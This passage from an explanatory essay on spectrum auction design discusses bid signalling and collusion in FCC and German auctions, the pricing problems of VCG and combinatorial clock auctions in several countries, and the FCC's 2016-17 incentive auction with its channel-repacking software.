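Yet the licences that companies won by signalling were not noticeably cheap. Cramton and Schwartz predicted their prices from those in markets where no one had won by signalling, using factors such as population, income and the number of early bidders. The estimated loss was $12 million to $18 million, in an auction that raised more than $2 billion. Punishments also raised some prices, by about $5.5 million in total, because companies like McLeod had to pay more to win back their licences.

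Cramton and Schwartz suspect that this comparison misses most of the losses, which they think came from the low prices the six companies paid across the whole auction. Companies signalled when a rival was already driving up the price. Rochester, for example, had risen from $568,000 to $1,059,000 by the time McLeod stopped bidding. When fear of retaliation kept a rival away, the licence sold cheaply and there was no signal to find.

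This is plausible, but the price gap doesn't prove it. SpectrumCo got a similar discount in 2006 by switching to cheaper licences, and some of the six companies may have been as flexible in 1996. AT&T won nearly half of the six companies' licences but started only four of the bouts. But the other five companies paid even less than AT&T for the D and E licences, an average of $2.07 a head.

### Evidence of intent

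The study's evidence of intent is circumstantial. Cramton and Schwartz, who began the work while advising the US Department of Justice, say the apparent signals may be coincidental and make no claim about what any bidder intended.

The federal appeals ruling *High Plains Wireless, L.P. v. Federal Communications Commission* (D.C. Circuit, 2002) describes a contest between Mercury, one of the six, and High Plains over Lubbock, Texas, which was market 264. Mercury bid $1,375,013 on Lubbock. The last three digits, 013, were the market number for Amarillo, which High Plains also wanted. When High Plains bid again, Mercury bid $1,615,264 on Amarillo, ending with Lubbock's number. High Plains stopped bidding for Lubbock and complained to the FCC. The executive in charge of Mercury's bidding later admitted to investigators that the company had used such bids to threaten others.

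The FCC imposed a $650,000 penalty and then withdrew it, because its rule against collusion had not made clear that code bids were forbidden. The court accepted this, although it thought the rule probably did cover code bids. It noted that the FCC had expected open bidding to help companies enforce deals made elsewhere, but had not foreseen that companies might collude through the bids themselves.

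The Justice Department sued Mercury, Omnipoint and 21st Century in November 1998. In *United States v. Omnipoint Corp.; United States v. 21st Century Bidding Corp* (1998), its case against Omnipoint concerned bids ending in 444, the market code for Toledo, Ohio. The department alleged that NextWave understood the bids and stopped bidding on Toledo, although it would have paid more. The companies settled without admitting anything and agreed to keep market codes out of future bids.

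### The German sale of 1999

In October 1999, Germany offered its four mobile operators ten blocks of spectrum in a simultaneous auction. *Low Price Equilibrium in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Grimm, Riedel and Wolfstetter, 2001) reports that observers expected days of bidding. The minimum bid was DM 1 million per block, and each new bid had to be at least 10 per cent above the last. Mannesmann opened with DM 36.36 million on each of blocks 1 to 5, DM 40 million on each of blocks 6 to 9 and DM 56 million on the larger block 10.

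Adding 10 per cent to 36.36 gives almost exactly 40. In the second round, T-Mobil bid DM 40.01 million on each of the first five blocks and did not bid on the others. Nobody bid in the third round, so the auction ended with each company winning five blocks. According to Klemperer, a T-Mobil manager said afterwards that there had been no agreement, but that the company had interpreted Mannesmann's first bid as an offer.

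Klemperer treats this as collusion by signal, backed by an implicit threat that Mannesmann would bid up the other five blocks if T-Mobil went after blocks 6 to 10. Grimm and colleagues, who had advised one of the bidders, argue that the result can be explained without collusion. In their model, two equally strong companies know each other's values, and each extra block is worth less than the one before. If Mannesmann tried for a sixth block, T-Mobil would defend its fifth, which is worth more to T-Mobil than a sixth is to Mannesmann. Mannesmann would end up with the same five blocks at higher prices.

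T-Mobil might still threaten to keep raising prices until Mannesmann settled for four. The activity rule, which is meant to keep auctions moving, makes this threat empty and so helps to end the auction too soon. Once Mannesmann has reduced its demand to five, it can't ask for more, so T-Mobil can end the auction immediately by taking five as well. Carrying out the threat would leave T-Mobil with five blocks at a higher price. Grimm and colleagues prove, for a slightly simplified auction, that an immediate equal split at the minimum price is the only equilibrium once one excludes empty threats and allows for small mistakes.

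Their model begins after the two smaller operators have left. They suggest that Mannesmann opened far above the minimum to drive out these operators, which already had spare spectrum. In the model, unlike in the two-unit example, the equal split is efficient, so a low price alone does not show that the licences went to the wrong companies.

### Menus and hidden names

From its sixteenth auction on, the FCC made bidders choose from a menu of set amounts, usually nine, which ended code bids. It also let each company withdraw bids in no more than two rounds, because some had made threatening bids and then withdrawn them.

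Bidders could still retaliate against rivals. *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) gives an example from 2006, when Cavalier bid on Hawaii, where T-Mobile had held the high bid for about sixty rounds. T-Mobile immediately bid on Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier had the high bid and T-Mobile had never bid before. Cavalier retook Columbia and never bid on Hawaii again.

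The FCC had considered hiding bidders' names in that auction, but only if competition looked weak, meaning that companies had signed up to bid for less than three times as much spectrum as was on offer. The ratio was 3.04, so the names stayed public. The FCC first hid bidders' names in 2008, in an auction of 700 MHz licences. MetroPCS objected that small companies needed to know who else was bidding to reassure their lenders, and Cramton, writing on behalf of AT&T, argued that secrecy would reduce efficiency.

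Bajari and Yeo compared four large auctions held between 1995 and 2008. In the first, which had neither menus nor hidden names, companies exceeded the minimum bid 49 per cent of the time. In the next two, which used menus, they did so less than 2 per cent of the time, although the menus still let them raise a price by 80 per cent or more. By the strictest of several definitions, there were 38 cases of retaliation in 2006 and 17 in 2008, even though companies placed more than twice as many bids in 2008.

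*Minimalist Market Design*, a 2024 account of such reforms, concludes that they substantially curbed tacit coordination. Bajari and Yeo are rightly more cautious. The bidders, licences and minimum prices also changed between auctions, and their data leave out the DEF auction, where the signalling was best documented. Bidders in 2008 could not see whom they would be punishing, so many of that year's 17 bouts were probably coincidences, and some of the 38 in 2006 may have been too.

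Hiding bidders' names does little to prevent demand reduction, because bidders can do it without communicating or knowing who their rivals are. Klemperer suggests selling fewer, larger lots, which are harder for bidders to divide among themselves.

### Does this behaviour fit equilibrium theory?

Auction theory largely explains how bidders kept prices down. Milgrom's theorem of 2000 assumes that companies bid in each round for whatever is most profitable at current prices, but that expectation failed. In the two-unit example, Ben would give up an average of 24 by bidding that way against a rival who had asked for one unit. Theorists have also found equilibria in auctions like the FCC's in which bidders divide the licences at low prices and punish anyone who departs from the arrangement.

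But the theory allows so many outcomes that results can easily agree with it. Grimm and colleagues show that, without their restriction on empty threats, any division of the blocks, at any price, is an equilibrium outcome as long as neither company loses money.

In the 3G auctions of 2000, bidders kept prices down in Austria but not in Germany. In Austria, six companies competed for twelve blocks of spectrum. The largest, Telekom Austria, announced beforehand that it would be satisfied with two and would bid for a third only if a rival did. Each company won two, at little more than the reserve price. A few months earlier, Germany had also offered twelve blocks, and six companies remained after a seventh quit. They could have stopped at two blocks each, but they kept bidding for three. Mannesmann and T-Mobil, which had divided the 1999 sale between them in two rounds, were the last to stop.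 All six companies still won two blocks each, but at higher prices.

Grimm and colleagues later proposed an explanation for the German bidding in 2000 also. Klemperer (2002) did not find it fully satisfactory and suggested, among other things, that the companies may have cared about doing better than their rivals. Germany raised about six times as much per head as Austria, and a theory that can fit both results after the fact would not have helped either government predict its own.

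The DEF auction is also harder to explain than the German sale of 1999. If companies had known one another's values and intentions, as in the German model, the threat of punishment would have been enough. Instead there were 37 bouts of punishment, and nearly half failed, which looks more like companies testing how far they could push one another. Some may have avoided signalling for fear of the law, and AT&T stopped using codes after one early attempt. But few companies used retaliating bids without codes, even though these were harder to challenge legally. Either most bidders missed a cheap way to save money, or signalling saved less than the price gap suggests.

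## Can package bidding with truthful pricing work in practice?

In theory, VCG pricing solves two of the main problems with the American and German spectrum auctions. Companies can bid on whole packages, which removes the exposure problem, and they have no reason to ask for less than they want, because each winner pays only the loss its presence causes the other bidders. Yet *Combinatorial Auctions in Practice* (Palacios-Huerta, Parkes and Steinberg, 2022) lists about 40 spectrum sales with package bids, and only one of them, in Sweden in 2011, used plain VCG pricing.

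### Why governments avoid VCG pricing

Suppose Ada offers 10 for licences A and B together and nothing for either alone, while Ben offers 10 for A and Cora offers 10 for B. The auctioneer gives A to Ben and B to Cora, for a total value of 20. Under VCG pricing, each winner pays the value that the other bidders lose because of that winner's presence. Without Ben, the others could have had a value of at most 10. With him, Cora still gets 10, so the others lose nothing and Ben pays nothing. Cora pays nothing for the same reason. The seller receives nothing for two licences for which Ada would have paid 10. If Cora had not bid, the winner would have paid 10, so adding a bidder reduced the revenue from 10 to zero. Ausubel and Milgrom, who devised the example, consider this reason enough to reject VCG pricing for most practical purposes.

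Losing bidders can also exploit the rule. Suppose Ben and Cora value their licences at only 2.5 each, so that Ada wins if everyone is honest. If Ben and Cora both bid 10 instead, each wins a licence for nothing. This works only if both exaggerate, because if Ben did so alone, he would pay 7.5 for a licence worth 2.5 to him. But a single bidder can get the same result by registering under two names. If Ben were Ada's only rival and valued each licence at 2.5, he could bid 10 for A under one name and 10 for B under the other, and win both for nothing.

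These weaknesses depend on Ada wanting both licences or neither. If she would pay 5 for either licence alone, Ben and Cora would each pay 5 in the first example, and the tricks would stop working. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that the weaknesses never appear when every bidder regards the licences as substitutes, and that one bidder who doesn't is enough to make them possible. Unfortunately, bidders like Ada are the main reason to allow package bids.

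Bidders also face an enormous number of packages. In Canada's 2014 auction, each national company had 18 options in each of 14 areas, or about 375 quadrillion possible packages.

### Core-adjusted prices

Regulators who wanted second-price rules with package bids mostly chose a modified version called core-adjusted pricing. In the example where the seller earned no revenue, Ada and the seller could both do better by ignoring the result and trading with each other at a price of, say, 5. An outcome is in the core if no group of bidders can make such a deal with the seller. Core-adjusted pricing starts from the VCG prices and raises them just enough that, judging by the bids, no such deal is possible. Ben and Cora must together pay as much as Ada's bid of 10, so each pays 5.

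With this adjustment, the auction is no longer strategy-proof. If Ben bids 4 instead of 10, he and Cora still beat Ada, but the VCG prices are now 0 for him and 6 for Cora. The auctioneer adds 2 to each, so Ben pays 2 instead of 5. If Cora also bids 4, their bids total only 8 and Ada wins both licences.

### The combinatorial clock auction

At an FCC conference in 2003, Ausubel, Cramton and Milgrom presented a design that combines such pricing with an open auction, which became known as the combinatorial clock auction. According to Ausubel and Baranov's *Market Design and the Evolution of the Combinatorial Clock Auction*, Trinidad and Tobago used it first, in 2005, and Britain followed in 2008.

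The auction begins with a clock phase, in which each type of licence has its own price and each company names the single package it wants at current prices. The price of a type rises when companies want more licences of that type than are on sale, and the phase ends when no type is oversubscribed. This phase is meant to show companies which packages they have a realistic chance of winning.

Companies then submit sealed supplementary bids, in which they can raise their earlier bids and add new packages. The auctioneer chooses the combination of bids from both phases with the highest total, accepting at most one bid from each company, and uses the same bids to calculate core-adjusted prices. Often a short final stage determines which specific frequencies each winner gets.

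Activity rules link the two main phases by treating a company's choices in the clock phase as evidence of its values. In Britain's 2013 auction, for example, Vodafone cut its demand from four blocks of one type to three when the price was £87.6 million per block. This showed that the fourth block was worth no more than that to Vodafone, so its sealed bid for four blocks could not exceed its bid for three by more than £87.6 million. Vodafone later bid exactly this difference. The rules let a company raise its bid for its last clock package without limit.

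### Bids that only affect rivals

*Are Dynamic Vickrey Auctions Practical?* (Levin and Skrzypacz, 2014) points out an awkward consequence of these rules. Suppose the clock phase ends with demand exactly equal to supply. Moving a block from Ada to Ben could then raise Ben's bid by at most the final clock price, and would lower Ada's by at least that much, so no permitted sealed bid can change who wins what. Under VCG pricing, a company's payment depends only on other companies' bids. Its own sealed bids therefore don't affect what it wins or pays, but they determine what its rivals pay.

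Levin and Skrzypacz consider two bidders, Ada and Ben, who compete for shares of a single band of spectrum. For each bidder, a little more spectrum is worth 2 minus the share they already have, so its value falls from 2 to 1 as their share grows from nothing to the whole band. At a price of p, an honest bidder asks for a share of 2 − p. If both are honest, the clock stops at a price of 1.5 and each gets half.

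Ada pays the difference between Ben's bid for the whole band and his bid for the share he wins. Suppose Ben is honest in the clock phase and then raises his sealed bids as far as the rules allow, so that the differences between them match his true values. If Ada wins a share x, the last bit costs her 1 + x and is worth 2 − x to her. These are equal at x = 1/2, so she should bid honestly.

But Ben may not raise his bids. In the clock phase he offered a price of 2 − q per unit for each share q, so his recorded bid for that share is q(2 − q), which is less than it is worth to him. If Ada's share is x, the last bit of it now costs her only 2x and is worth 2 − x to her. These are equal when x = 2/3, so she should exaggerate her demand by holding out for two thirds of the band.

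Ben can also raise the price Ada pays. If he asks for the whole band until the price reaches 1.5 and only then drops to half, the rules let him submit a sealed bid of 1.5 for the whole band. Ada then pays 0.75 for her half instead of 0.625, while Ben's share and payment stay the same. If she expects this, she should ask for only a third.

| What Ada expects of Ben | Her best share | What she pays | Her gain |
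|---|---|---|---|
| He raises his sealed bids to match his values | 1/2 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| He leaves his bids as they are | 2/3 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| He inflates his demand to raise her costs | 1/3 | 0.44 | 0.17 |

Honest bidding by both is still an equilibrium, but only if each sets their sealed bids at the right level even though neither gains anything by doing so. Ada therefore has to guess how Ben will make a choice that doesn't matter to him, whereas in a sealed-bid VCG auction she could ignore his plans.

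In reality, Ben may well care what Ada pays. A competitor that pays more has less left to spend on its network, and managers look bad if they paid more than a rival for similar spectrum. Janssen and Kasberger (2019), in *On the clock of the combinatorial clock auction*, study bidders who maximize their own profit but, between equally profitable options, prefer the one that costs their rivals more. Such bidders exaggerate their demand early in the clock phase so that they can make higher sealed bids later. Strong bidders therefore have reason to hide their strength, and the clock phase reveals less than it should. If bidders are uncertain enough about each other, none of the equilibria is efficient.

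### Austria, 2013

In the autumn of 2013, Austria offered 28 blocks of spectrum in the 800, 900 and 1800 MHz bands. The only bidders were its three mobile operators: A1 Telekom, T-Mobile and Hutchison, which had recently taken over a fourth, Orange. Each could win up to half of the spectrum, so two could in principle leave the third with nothing.

The clock phase lasted 72 rounds. The regulator, RTR, worried that three companies could easily collude, so at first it did not tell them how far total demand exceeded supply. By round 39 the combined price of all the blocks had reached about €1.5 billion, and demand was still 15 per cent above supply. The regulator saw no sign of collusion and began to release more information so that the companies could quickly settle on a division of the blocks. To its surprise, they went on bidding as before. The clock phase ended with a combined price of just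 over €2 billion, but under the second-price rule the companies would have paid only about €770 million if the auction had stopped there.

Each company could then submit up to 3,000 supplementary bids, and together they submitted more than 4,000. More than 65 per cent of these were for the largest packages allowed, each containing about half of the spectrum. The companies bid almost as much as the activity rules permitted on these packages, but sometimes only 60 to 70 per cent of the limit on smaller ones. Revenue was €2.01 billion, and RTR's *Result of the 2013 multiband auction driven by consistently offensive bidding strategy* (2013) estimates that it would have been about €1 billion without the bids on very large packages. According to RTR's *Multiband Auction 800/900/1800 MHz (2013)*, A1 paid €1.03 billion for 14 blocks, T-Mobile €654 million for 9 and Hutchison €330 million for 5.

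RTR blamed the price on the companies' aggressive bidding. Two of the three took the result to court, and RTR's *Multiband Auction 2013* (2014) sets out their objections and its replies. They argued that the threat of winning nothing had forced them to bid more than the spectrum was worth, or to try to knock out a rival first. They also complained that the limit of half the spectrum was too high, that the regulator had kept too much secret, and that the price was high by international standards. One bidder put the excess at €1 billion or more.

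RTR's reply about the knockout threat is convincing on one point. A rival could shut a company out only by offering more for the extra spectrum in a large package than that company offered for its own smaller one. The company could therefore protect itself by bidding high on the smaller package, and it could raise its bid on its last clock package without limit. High bids on large packages could only threaten its rivals or raise the prices they paid. By round 58, the companies had also reduced their demand enough to leave room for all three.

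This makes self-defence a poor explanation for most of the 4,000 bids, but the alternative is less certain. RTR has never published the individual bids, and not all the large ones were bluffs, since A1 won the maximum. RTR was also defending its own design. It could say that any company still bidding at the end of the clock phase could guarantee itself a package, but doing so meant risking having to pay a very large sum. The generous limit on how much one company could win also made the huge bids possible. RTR defended the limit by arguing that A1 had about 45 per cent of the country's mobile customers, and that a tight limit could have encouraged companies to reduce demand and buy at the minimum price.

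RTR estimated that the 800 MHz spectrum cost €0.98 per MHz per inhabitant in Austria, compared with €0.77 in Germany and €0.51 in Britain. But two operators in a similar Dutch auction in 2012 paid slightly more per MHz for their packages than any Austrian company did. The Administrative Court upheld the Austrian result in December 2014.

The companies could have cut their combined bill by about half if they had all left out their bids on very large packages. In *(Un)expected Bidder Behavior in Spectrum Auctions*, Kroemer, Bichler and Goetzendorff (2015) compare such a situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does what is individually best and all end up worse off. The comparison holds only if companies benefit when a rival pays more. In the model, companies that cared only about their own profit would have no reason either to make those bids or to avoid them.

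### Switzerland: different prices for similar spectrum

The companies in Austria may have had the Swiss auction of February 2012 in mind. Orange, Sunrise and Swisscom paid 996 million francs in total, according to *Auction of mobile phone frequencies in 2012* (2019), a page by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. Sunrise paid about 482 million of this, while a rival paid about 360 million for almost the same spectrum.

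Such gaps are a normal result of VCG pricing. Suppose Ada and Ben each bid 5 for one of two identical blocks, and Ben also bids 9 for both. The auctioneer gives them one block each, because 5 + 5 is more than 9. Ada pays 4, because Ben would get 9 in value without her and gets 5 with her. Ben pays nothing, because Ada did not bid for a second block. Ada pays 4 only because Ben bid for both blocks, even though that bid had no chance of winning.

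If a second block really was worth 4 to Ben, he was bidding honestly. So the Swiss gap does not prove that anyone tried to hurt Sunrise. But it gave later bidders who wanted to avoid paying more than their competitors a good reason to bid high on packages they did not expect to win.

### Britain and Canada: what the bids show

Britain and Canada published their bids, which show how companies used the sealed phase. In Britain's 2013 sale, seven companies competed for 28 licences, and the winners paid over £2 billion. Vodafone submitted 94 supplementary bids, covering nearly every combination it could have wanted, and the differences between the bid amounts matched the prices at which it had reduced its demand. Telefonica wanted similar spectrum but submitted only a handful of bids, offering very little for any spectrum beyond the package it won. Levin and Skrzypacz interpret the two companies'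 bidding as the first two cases of their example.

The same contrast appeared in Canada in 2014. Bell and Telus each submitted more than 500 supplementary bids, mostly at or near the limit. Rogers submitted about a dozen and paid 62 per cent of the 5.27 billion Canadian dollars raised. By submitting so few bids in the sealed phase, Rogers probably kept its rivals' bills down while they pushed up its own. But Rogers was also the strongest bidder and sought better frequencies, so the difference in tactics can explain only part of the gap in payments.

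Kroemer and colleagues asked whether companies had bid honestly in the clock phase, meaning that they chose the most profitable package at current prices in each round. Outsiders don't know a company's values, but some sequences of bids are inconsistent with any fixed set of values. Suppose Ada picks licence A when A costs 10 and B costs 50, but switches to B when A costs 30 and B costs 80. No fixed values fit both choices, because the first implies that B is worth at most 40 more to her than A, and the second implies that it is worth at least 50 more.

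Kroemer and colleagues measured consistency on a scale where 1 means a bidder's choices fit together perfectly. In the British clock phase the median score was 0.995, but it fell to 0.81 once they included the supplementary bids. In Canada, the three national companies scored between 0.87 and 0.98 for the clock phase and between 0.16 and 0.45 for all bids. The Canadian figures are estimates, because the government did not publish the clock prices and they had to be reconstructed.

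A low score does not necessarily mean that a bidder made a mistake. Telefonica scored a perfect 1 in the clock phase but only 0.47 overall, and a company that deliberately leaves its recorded bids unchanged will get a result like this. Budgets and learning from rivals during the auction can also make bids look inconsistent. Some small Canadian companies bid in areas where they did not operate, perhaps to keep their right to bid later while holding prices down in their home areas.

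Inconsistent clock bids can do harm because they lower the limits on a company's bids in the sealed phase. Kroemer and colleagues found that many British and Canadian bids were at or close to these limits, and suspect that the companies wanted to bid more. That is possible, but honest bidders like Vodafone would also bid at the limit, and so would companies trying to raise their rivals' costs.

### Eight packages out of 2,400

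Laboratory experiments avoid this difficulty because the experimenter assigns the values. In *Efficiency, Auctioneer Revenue, and Bidding Behavior in the Combinatorial Clock Auction* (Bichler, Shabalin and Wolf, 2012), four bidders competed for 24 blocks in four bands. Each could bid on up to 2,400 packages in the sealed phase but bid on only 8.3 on average. The auctioneer treats a missing bid as a value of zero, so some blocks stayed unsold even though bidders wanted them. The combinatorial clock auction achieved 89.3 per cent of the possible value, compared with 98.5 per cent for the simultaneous multiple-round auction, and raised less money.

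Bichler and colleagues also ran competitions in which teams of two learned about known tactics and equilibrium strategies and had two weeks to plan. These teams bid in much the same way, so lack of preparation does not seem to explain this behavior. They may not have understood the pricing rule, or they may have picked a few packages that looked promising because working through thousands was impractical. Real companies have far more money and advice, but the British ones also submitted only about 40 supplementary bids on average, even though the larger companies could have bid on 750 packages.

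Kroemer and colleagues used simulations to separate the effects of missing and inconsistent bids. When simulated bidders bid honestly in the clock phase, bidding on 50 additional packages each was enough to raise efficiency above 99 per cent. When the simulation started from the human subjects' clock bids, efficiency reached only 95 per cent, even if the bidders then bid on every package as honestly as the rules allowed. For 57 per cent of the subjects' own supplementary bids, the rules capped the bid below the package's true value.

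In these experiments and in Britain, the supplementary bids mattered more than in Levin and Skrzypacz's model. They changed the allocation in 14 of the 16 laboratory auctions, and in those 14 about 35 per cent of the licences changed winners. In Britain, about 19 per cent did. Levin and Skrzypacz assume that the clock phase ends with every licence taken. In the laboratory, some licences were often left over, which gave bidders good reason to take their supplementary bids seriously.

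### What regulators chose next

Ausubel and Baranov consider the existing activity rules too weak and have suggested a stricter one that would make companies bid consistently throughout the auction. Levin and Skrzypacz expect this to stop bidders from leaving their sealed bids too low, but not from inflating their demand to hurt rivals. Kroemer and colleagues add that few people could obey such a rule in a large auction without software to bid for them, and that with such software the clock phase would be little more than another sealed-bid round.

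Several regulators have instead gone back to charging companies what they bid. In 2016 Denmark introduced the combinatorial multi-round ascending auction, in which companies can bid on several packages in each round and winners pay their own bids. Denmark used it again in 2019, and Norway used it in 2020. Canada, Mexico, Montenegro and Ireland were still holding combinatorial clock auctions between 2015 and 2017, but Palacios-Huerta and colleagues' list, which runs to May 2020, includes no clock auction with core-adjusted prices after Ireland's in 2017.

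When Austria was preparing its next sale, RTR asked outside experts to review the options. In *Comments on "Auction design proposals for the award of frequencies"*, Seifert, Kreiß and Ehrhart (2019) clearly preferred the Danish format to the combinatorial clock auction. They objected to the clock auction's second-price rule, the incentive to raise competitors' prices, and the risk that a bidder would win nothing. They also noted that a company's budget is often smaller than the value it places on a large package, so it may be unable to bid its true value even if it wants to. But they warned that the Danish format might encourage demand reduction, because a company can bid for a large package while also listing smaller ones it would accept at the reserve price, in the hope that the others will do the same.

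The newest auctions have either dropped package bids, as in the American sales of 2026 and 2027, or limited their role. In October 2025, Switzerland published draft rules for reassigning more than half of its mobile spectrum. Each operator could first take a fixed portfolio, and clock auctions would then allocate the rest. Sunrise, which paid the most in 2012, supports the clock format and the portfolios in its *Consultation responses on the draft tender documents* (2025). It objects to high reserve prices, small portfolios and limits that would let Swisscom win too much, and it would prefer the government to renew the existing licences without an auction.

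## How did the United States buy back television spectrum by auction?

By 2010, other users already held most of the American spectrum suited to mobile phones. Television stations held a large block of it, although only about one in ten households with a television still watched over the air. The FCC proposed to buy some of these frequencies and resell them in what became known as the incentive auction. Congress authorised the auction in 2012, and bidding ran from 29 March 2016 to 30 March 2017.

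In a reverse auction, stations offered to give up their channels for payment. The FCC planned to repack the remaining stations, moving them closer together on lower channels to clear a continuous block of spectrum. Mobile carriers then bid for that block in a forward auction. If their bids did not cover the cost, the FCC reduced the amount of spectrum it was trying to clear, and both auctions resumed.

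### Making stations compete

Carriers need the same frequencies over a wide area, so one station that holds out can block a deal. Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and Segal (2017), who advised the FCC, illustrate this in *Economics and computer science of a radio spectrum reallocation* with three stations in a north-south line. The northern and southern stations both use channel 4, while the central one uses channel 3 because it would interfere with both neighbours if it also used channel 4.

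Suppose a carrier would pay 100 for channel 4, and the two stations using it are worth 20 each. If each station owns the right to its channel, either can hold out for nearly 80, the carrier's 100 minus the other station's 20. If both did so, they would be asking for nearly 160 in total, and the deal would collapse.

The 2012 law gave each station a right to keep reaching its viewers, but not necessarily on its current channel. The FCC could therefore buy the central station instead and move the other two to channel 3. If the central station would sell for 50, its two neighbours would lose the sale if they asked for more than 50 in total.

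### The falling clock

The FCC set each station's opening price according to how many people it reached and how many restrictions it would place on other stations' channels. Prices then fell by the same percentage for every station still in the auction. In each round, the auction system went through these stations one at a time:

1. The computer checked whether the station could still have a channel alongside all those that were staying on the air.
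2. If it could, the FCC offered a lower price. The owner either accepted or left the auction for good, keeping the station and receiving nothing.
3. If it could not, the computer froze the station's price. The FCC would buy the station at that price unless it later lowered its target.

The reverse auction paused when every station had either left the auction or had its price frozen. Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues (2025), in *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction*, give an example with three stations and room for only one on the air. Ada's station is worth $100 million to her, Cora's $300 million and Ben's $500 million. The price starts at $900 million for each. When it reaches $500 million, Ben leaves the auction. Neither of the other stations now fits, so the computer freezes both their prices at $500 million. The FCC pays $1 billion in total, and Ben's station, the most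 valuable, stays on the air.

### Fitting the remaining stations together

In the real auction, the computer had to find channels for most of nearly 3,000 American and Canadian stations. To simplify the task, the FCC required only that interference from any single station not reduce another's audience by more than 0.5 per cent. Engineers could then list in advance which pairs of stations could not use the same or nearby channels. The list contained about 2.6 million restrictions.

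The problem resembles colouring a map with a limited number of colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. Computer scientists call the general version graph colouring. It is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly, and most experts believe none exists. Trying every possibility would be hopeless, because the number of ways to assign the channels has more than 4,000 digits.

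Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown (2017) describe SATFC, the program they built for the task, in *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking*. It only had to solve problems likely to arise among the actual stations, and each check added one station to a group that the program had already fit together. Usually it could fit the new station in without changing the other stations' channels.

When that failed, SATFC turned the problem into a long logical formula whose variables stood for statements such as "station A is on channel 20". The formula required every station to have a channel and ruled out the forbidden combinations. Eight algorithms worked on it in parallel and could reuse solutions to similar problems. The team chose the algorithms' settings by automatic search, using problems from simulated auctions.

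The FCC allowed one minute per problem, according to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018). In Newman and colleagues' simulations, SATFC solved more than 95 per cent of problems in time. When SATFC ran out of time, the auction assumed that the station would not fit and froze the station's price. The FCC might then pay too much, or buy a station it did not need, but it would never promise a station a channel that did not exist. The real auction required about 75,000 checks, and the FCC occasionally had to pause it because the computer had not finished.

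### Why an owner of one station needs no calculation

Ada's best strategy is to stay in while the price is above 100 and leave when it reaches 100. Suppose the price is now 400. If she leaves, she gains nothing. If she stays, at worst the price keeps falling and she leaves later, also gaining nothing. Once the price reaches 100, she cannot gain by staying, because the price never rises.

This makes the clock obviously strategy-proof, a term Shengwu Li introduced in 2017. In such a mechanism, whenever a participant could first deviate from honest play, the worst outcome of staying honest is at least as good as the best outcome of deviating.

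A sealed-bid auction with VCG pricing is strategy-proof but not obviously so. Under VCG pricing, the government pays each chosen station the highest amount it could have asked for and still been chosen. Ada and Cora would again receive 500 each. Suppose Ada considers asking for 200 instead of her true value of 100. The best result of asking for 200 is that she sells for 500 and gains 400, while the worst result of bidding honestly is that she gains nothing, so honesty is not obviously better.

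To see that honest bidding is best, a bidder has to hold her rivals' bids fixed and compare an honest bid with the alternative case by case, as in a second-price auction. People may miss this reasoning, which could be why laboratory bidders are more often honest in open auctions than in sealed-bid ones.

Milgrom and Segal (2019), in *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation*, point out that the owner of a single station doesn't have to understand or trust the rule that lowers the prices. She only needs to know that her price can't rise and that she can leave whenever it falls. Honest bidding is therefore still best for her even if SATFC runs out of time. They also prove that no group of such owners can all gain by deviating from honest bidding together, as long as they cannot pay one another.

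VCG pricing also requires much more precise computation, because each payment is the difference between two large totals. With 2,000 stations, a 1 per cent error in either total would change one station's payment by 20 times the value of an average station. In Milgrom and Segal's five smaller simulations, the clock auction on average cost the government 24 per cent less than VCG pricing. The value lost by taking stations off the air was about 5 per cent above the minimum.

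### Four attempts to cover the cost

The forward auction was a clock auction with rising prices for blocks of spectrum in 416 areas. It could finish only when the proceeds covered the payments to stations, the cost of moving the other stations and the FCC's expenses, and the average price in the largest areas reached a set minimum. It took four stages to meet these conditions.

| Stage | Spectrum to clear (MHz) | Cost of buying stations ($ billion) | Carriers' bids ($ billion) |
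|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | 86.4 | 23.1 |
| 2 | 114 | 54.6 | 21.5 |
| 3 | 108 | 40.3 | 19.7 |
| 4 | 84 | 10.1 | 19.6 |

The FCC cleared 84 MHz, or 14 television channels. It sold 70 MHz to carriers and left the rest for unlicensed use. It paid 175 stations, of which 145 went off the air and 30 moved to less desirable television frequencies. After a final phase in which carriers bid for specific frequencies, gross revenue came to $19.8 billion. More than $7 billion of that remained for the Treasury.

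Many forecasts had been much higher. The Technology Policy Institute's *Don't Be Disappointed by the FCC's Incentive Auction* cites estimates of $25 billion to $35 billion from JP Morgan and as much as $70 billion to $80 billion from other analysts. It attributes the highest figures to the AWS-3 auction of 2015, where carriers paid more than twice what analysts expected.

Carriers offered only $23.1 billion even for the largest amount of spectrum, so the reverse auction's design does not explain the gap. Sprint stayed out, Verizon qualified but never bid, and AT&T tried to withdraw during the first stage. When Ausubel, Aperjis and Baranov (2017), in *Market Design and the FCC Incentive Auction*, simulated the AWS-3 auction with Verizon absent and AT&T leaving early, revenue fell from $41.3 billion to $16.5 billion.

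Ausubel and colleagues, who worked on the incentive auction, also argue that 84 MHz was the efficient amount to clear. Clearing 108 MHz would have given carriers only one more 10 MHz block, because the FCC had to leave gaps around a channel reserved for radio astronomy. It would also have cost the FCC another $30 billion, more than carriers bid for the first seven blocks together. But the stations were worth less to their owners than the FCC would have had to pay for them. The cost to society was therefore lower, and the comparison makes a weaker case for stopping at 84 MHz than it seems to.

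### Withholding one station to sell another for more

The argument for honest bidding assumes that each owner has one station. Suppose Ada also owns Cora's station. If she bids honestly on both, she sells them for 500 each and gains 400 + 200 = 600. But she can withdraw Cora's station at the opening price of 900. That station then takes the only channel, so the computer immediately freezes the other two prices at 900. Ada sells her own station for a gain of 800 and keeps Cora's.

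The FCC still buys two stations but pays 1,800 instead of 1,000. Ben gains 400 without doing anything unusual. The auction also becomes less efficient because a station worth 300 stays on the air instead of one worth 500.

This is the seller's counterpart to demand reduction. It works best when the owner withdraws a station that would fetch a low price in the auction but is valuable as a business, and sells one that would fetch a high price. It is risky because the owner doesn't know which other stations are still in the auction and may give up a sale without raising any price.

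Many owners were in a position to try it. Most of the buying took place in the UHF band, where groups with at least two stations owned 637 of the 930 stations entered. Three private equity firms had bought 48 stations before the auction, apparently to resell them to the FCC, but they sold only 19 in the auction. They sold another 26 soon afterwards, mostly at a loss.

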